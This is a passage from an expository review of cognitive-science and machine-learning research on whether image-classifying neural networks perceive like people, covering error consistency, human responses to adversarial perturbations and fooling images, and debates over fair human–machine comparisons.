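This is partly arithmetic, because a model can match people's errors most closely when it is about as accurate as they are, and people are right 72% of the time on the model-vs-human benchmark. A model well below that level can agree more closely with people as it becomes more accurate, but once it is above that level, each further gain removes errors it could have shared with them. Wolff and colleagues found this pattern in OpenCLIP models, whose error consistency tended to be highest when their accuracy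 was close to people's.

They also think the trade-off is more fundamental, because a machine that is more accurate than people must use features that people do not. Greater accuracy alone does not show this. The people in these experiments saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, and some of their errors were presumably lapses of attention. A model could use exactly the same features and be more accurate because it applied them more reliably. Error consistency would then fall even though the model and the people saw in the same way. Comparing models with people who have had time to look would be fairer, but those people make so few errors that the measure becomes unreliable.

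### Training models on human answers

Developers could train networks directly for human-like perception if accuracy alone does not produce it. Wolff and colleagues mention earlier attempts to improve networks with people's judgements of which objects are similar, and note that few researchers have optimised error consistency itself. They did so in a limited way, leaving OpenCLIP's weights unchanged and training only a filter that controls how much coarse and fine detail reaches the model. The training rewarded answers that were right where people tended to be right and wrong where people tended to be wrong.

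The learned filter mostly removed fine detail and raised error consistency to 0.38, compared with 0.37 for the plain blur. Even this small gain is doubtful, because the filter had 12,544 adjustable parameters and the team trained and scored it on the same set of fewer than 12,000 pictures. The similarity between the two filters is better evidence that blurring suits these experiments than that training on human answers makes a model see as people do.

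Training a model on people's answers to a fixed set of pictures has the same limit as a benchmark, because the model can learn to reproduce those answers without responding like people to other pictures. Tausani and colleagues suggest also training on images from the search itself, both those that people recognise and those they do not. The model would then need to be tested with new searches, because its remaining differences from people would be in images the earlier searches had not found.

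## Whether people are fooled by the same images

The third premise of the argument about benchmarks is that a system with human-like perception would largely agree with people about the inputs that fool networks. Critics can object that these inputs fool people too, or that people can at least tell how a network classifies them. They can also argue that the comparison is unfair, or that inputs nobody encounters have no bearing on perception.

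### Brief glimpses

An adversarial example cannot fool a person if, by definition, it changes a model's label but not a person's. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) therefore counted an answer as a mistake if it differed from the label people gave the unaltered picture.

"Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans" used three pairs of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. The researchers changed each pixel value by up to 32, on a scale of 0 to 255, so that ten networks would assign the picture to the other class in its pair. Before reaching a network, each picture passed through a filter that blurs the outer parts more than the centre, as the eye does. Thirty-eight people then saw the pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by flashes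 of random patterns, and pressed one of two buttons to choose a class.

A change of 32/255 is visible on a screen, so it could cause mistakes just by degrading the picture. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it. The original perturbations fooled two networks 57–89% of the time, though neither network had been used to make them. The upside-down ones changed those networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of the pictures.

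People also made more mistakes with the original perturbations than with the upside-down ones. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report a difference in error rates of 4 to 9 percentage points from an experiment with the same design and number of participants. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They chose the attack's target more than half the time, so the perturbations did more than hide the original object.

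People generally labelled the altered pictures correctly when they had no time limit. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. Slower feedback in the brain may correct an early mistake, which would give people a source of robustness that these networks lack. Alternatively, people may have adversarial examples of their own, which attacks on networks without feedback do not find. Under either explanation, people who have time to look label these pictures differently from the networks.

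### Very small changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues also ran experiments without a time limit, using changes of only 2 to 16 steps out of 255. Each trial showed two altered copies of the same picture side by side until the person answered. In one experiment, with 389 people, both copies might show an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People were asked which looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck. The omelette gives no reason to pick either one, so the experiment can detect even a very weak influence from the alterations.

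Across all sizes of change, people chose the copy that the attack favoured 5 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected by chance. With changes of only two steps, people chose that copy on 52% of trials, while a network not used to make the pictures chose it on 85.3%.

Suppose the perturbation decides the answer on a share f of the trials and a coin toss decides the rest. The favoured copy then wins on a share of

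1/2 + f/2

so f is 4% for people and about 71% for the network. Lapses of attention bring the human figure closer to chance, but Veerabadran and colleagues consider this a minor factor.

Even this comparison understates the difference between people and networks, because the task was designed to reveal weak influences. When people had to name what a single altered picture showed, they made relatively few mistakes, even with changes of 16 steps. Someone who chooses one copy 52% of the time still sees both as omelettes, while an attacked network confidently classifies one of them as a cat.

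People are somewhat sensitive to adversarial perturbations. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks respond to some of the same subtle statistical patterns in natural images. But people and ordinary networks still give most of the altered images different labels.

### Changes that do redirect people

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo produced a much larger effect in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023). They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 to withstand changes with an L2 norm of up to 3, then attacked it with changes of up to 30. People saw each altered picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine animal categories.

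About 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original picture. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Results were similar for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. Perturbations of the same size made with a standard ResNet-50 had almost no effect on people. Blending in a photograph from the target category, within the same size limit, also had almost no effect.

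A norm of 30 is far more than robustness tests normally allow. Spread evenly over 150,528 pixel values, it changes each one by about 20/255, whereas the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 permits an L2 norm of at most 6.1. It is still small compared with the distance between two ImageNet pictures, which is typically about 130, and people's answers withstand random noise with a norm of 30. The best targeted attacks needed a norm of about 9 before people chose the target even 10% of the time, but Ford and colleagues found a network error only 0.024 away from one ImageNet picture.

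Fairly small changes to an ordinary photograph can change how people label it, though much smaller changes can alter a standard network's label. Human vision therefore does not prove that perfect robustness is possible at every size of perturbation.

If an altered picture of a dog makes both a robust network and a person answer "cat", the picture arguably shows a cat. Some apparent adversarial examples for robust networks are therefore images that people would classify the same way. This weakens the first premise for those networks, but only partly, because people typically needed a perturbation about twice as large to be disrupted as much. This argument doesn't apply to standard networks, because the perturbations that fool them barely change people's answers.

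Brain recordings provide similar evidence. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022), Guo, Lee and colleagues developed a way to attack primate brain activity directly and found that neurons in the visual system were about as susceptible to adversarial perturbations as robustly trained networks. According to Gaziv and colleagues, robust networks could also predict which tiny image changes would strongly affect particular recording sites in the brain.

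However, the brain could be robust as a whole even if its individual neurons are not. Suppose the label a person gives an image depends on the average activity of 1,000 neurons. A perturbation that raises one neuron's activity by 10 units and leaves the rest unchanged would raise the average by only 0.01. The finding about individual neurons undermines the idea that people resist attacks because each neuron does, but it cannot show that people and robust networks would give the same labels.

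### Guessing the network's label

People might also understand a network's label even if they would never have given it themselves. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told people that a machine had labeled some pictures in surprising ways and asked them to guess the labels. In the first experiment, people saw 48 fooling images made by Nguyen and colleagues, each with the network's label and one random alternative. They chose the network's label 74% of the time.

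Other experiments offered all 48 labels at once, or showed altered digits, visual static, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, or computer models of objects with misleading textures. In one version, people chose the best label for each picture without being told about a machine. In every experiment, more than 80% of people agreed with the network more often than would be expected by chance.

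Matching the network more often than chance is a low bar with 48 images and 48 labels, because someone guessing at random will match it only once on average. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point out that Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with at least two matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of those with exactly one. People guessing at random would get at least two matches 26.4% of the time and exactly one 37.2% of the time, so 45% of them would be counted as agreeing with the network.

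Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average agreement instead:

| Task | People above chance | Average agreement | Agreement from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images, network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images, guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images, "What is this?" with 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
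| Static, choose the matching image from eight | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 89% | 16% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy corner | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with misleading textures | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the network on as many as half the images. On average they matched it on 10%, which is still almost five times the rate expected from guessing and needs an explanation.

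Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using obvious features, such as colour, to rule out labels. To test this, they showed people ten of the fooling images, each with four labels that fitted its visible features. For an image containing a fluorescent orange curve, which the network labelled "volcano", the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random. The network had chosen its labels with over 99% confidence, even though it could have chosen any of the alternatives.

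Agreement also depended on which images were chosen. People agreed with the network well above chance on the fooling images that best resembled their class, but below chance on the worst examples from the same classes. Dujmović and colleagues also made new static-like images to fool AlexNet and ResNet-18. People could not match these to their classes, and did no better than chance on any single image.

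Zhou and Firestone conjecture that when visible noise in an image fools many networks in varied conditions, people will tend to see a resemblance to the target class. Dujmović and colleagues tested images that fooled at least nine out of ten networks. People agreed with the networks more often than chance when the alternative labels were random, but less often than chance when the alternatives shared visible features with the image. These images therefore resemble their target class more than they resemble an arbitrary class, but not more than they resemble other classes with similar colours and shapes.

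Zhou and Firestone themselves distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. Similarly, a person who says that a golden blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel has not classified it as a bagel. Their experiments show that "meaningless" is too strong a word for many fooling images, but not that people would classify those images as the network does.

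### Making the comparison fair

People and networks can behave differently for reasons other than perception. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it does when asked to show it). Babies drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. Their poor hand control had hidden what they knew. Firestone argues that researchers should allow for similar limits on performance before they conclude that people and networks see differently.

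A person can describe an image as noise or stripes, but an ordinary ImageNet classifier must choose from 1,000 labels. If it gives "crossword puzzle" 99% confidence, that label scored far above the others, but the network may not represent the image as a real crossword puzzle. However, Zhou and Firestone restricted people's answers in a similar way, and agreement with the network remained low when there were many labels. The limited set of labels also can't explain why a network labels an altered photograph of a cat "ostrich", because the correct label was available.

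A fair comparison must also allow for the limits of human eyesight. Some perturbations are too small to change any pixel on an ordinary screen, so people never see them, and the eye may not pick up larger ones. Firestone cites the artificial retina of Elsayed and colleagues, which blurs a network's input as the eye does, as a good way to put people and networks on equal terms. However, their results also show that this blurring explains little of the difference between the two. One network trained with the artificial retina labelled none of the attacked pictures correctly, although it was right on 77–87% of pictures with the perturbation turned upside down.

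Dujmović and colleagues add that some attacks alter an object's colour or pose, changes that people can easily see. These attacks work because the network depends on a feature that people ignore. Eyesight seems to matter more for other kinds of error, since Wolff and colleagues (2026) brought a model's errors on distorted pictures closer to people's just by blurring its input.

The human standard can be unfair as well. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", or scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Robust accuracy risks this because it is scored as if people would keep the original label under every permitted perturbation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), people labeled attacked images, and some had really changed class. A network that gives the new label to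 such an image agrees with people, but the test marks it wrong.

Suppose people see 8 out of 100 attacked images as having changed class. A model that agreed with people on every image would then have a robust accuracy of 92%. Correcting for this matters most for robust networks, because attacks on them are more likely to make changes that people recognise, but it cannot explain a robust accuracy of zero in a standard network.

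Testing people and networks under the same conditions can also confirm that they differ. Firestone describes nine networks that could not reliably learn to detect whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. People and networks chose between the same two answers, and the researchers had ruled out eyesight as the cause of the difference. The two-choice experiment by Reznik and colleagues (2026) came close to such a test for adversarial inputs, and it also found a gap between robust networks and people.

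*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024, revised December 2025) extends the debate about fair tests beyond vision by applying Firestone's distinction between performance and competence to language models. The distinction also weakens benchmark scores as evidence of human-like perception, because systems that behave similarly can differ in competence.

### Inputs that nobody meets

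Perhaps an account of perception needs to cover only what people actually see, and cameras almost never produce the static or the precisely altered photographs in these experiments. This argument is much stronger for a noise image labelled "cat" than for a photograph changed in ways people can't see.

Two pupils might both know every product up to 12 × 12, one by multiplying and the other from memory. Asking them for 13 × 17 can reveal the difference, even if no exam includes that question. They would reveal much less by answering "blue × 7", because it has no right answer and a pupil who has to write down a number might write anything.

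Ordinary training does not teach a network what to do with images of random noise, and the network cannot answer "none of these". When it labels such an image "cat", the label may therefore be weak evidence of how it recognises cats in photographs. Someone who claims only that the network sorts photographs as people do can ignore the label. The claim that the network perceives as people do in general is harder to defend, because people looking at the same image see noise and no cat.

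A person looking at the altered photograph sees an ordinary picture of a cat and has no doubt about the answer. Its exact pixel values may never occur again, but that is also true of almost any new photograph. Attackers can also make physical objects that fool networks. Zhou and Firestone's textured objects included an orange that networks mistook for a power drill from several angles, and someone could print such an object and put it on a table. The altered photograph therefore counts against a claim of human-like perception even if the claim is limited to things that people see.

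Unusual inputs can help researchers find differences between networks and the brain. *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks and the Human Brain* uses adversarial images for this purpose, while accepting that networks can still help explain how the brain works.

An altered photograph can show how a network classifies ordinary ones, depending on why the attack works. An attack that uses only random weights left over from before training, like the faint tints that mislead a classifier trained on greyscale pictures, reveals nothing about how the network classifies its usual pictures. If an attack uses non-robust features, it exposes an existing difference between the network and people, because those features also help determine the network's labels for ordinary photographs.

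Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues from the findings of Ilyas and colleagues that networks may be detecting patterns that predict the class but that people cannot perceive. On this reading, the findings challenge the earlier, common assumption that adversarial examples fool networks because the networks have learned accidental noise in their training pictures. A label that looks absurd could then rest on evidence that is normally reliable but that an attacker has faked.

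"Cannot perceive" may be slightly too strong, given the small biases that Veerabadran and colleagues measured. It is also unclear which invisible patterns deserve trust. Buckner calls for a theory of artefacts, which are patterns that come from how people collected or processed the data. If photographers used a flash more often for cats than for dogs, the glare would help a network score well on any test set from the same source, even though glare is not a property of cats. Other hidden patterns might be real properties of cats that people have never noticed.

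If Buckner is right, not every adversarial example proves that a network has learned nonsense, and some of what it has learned could be useful to people. But the third premise is only that human-like perception involves similar responses, and it doesn't assume that every difference is a defect. A network that labels photographs by patterns people cannot perceive does not see the photographs as people do, even if the patterns are real and the labels are correct.
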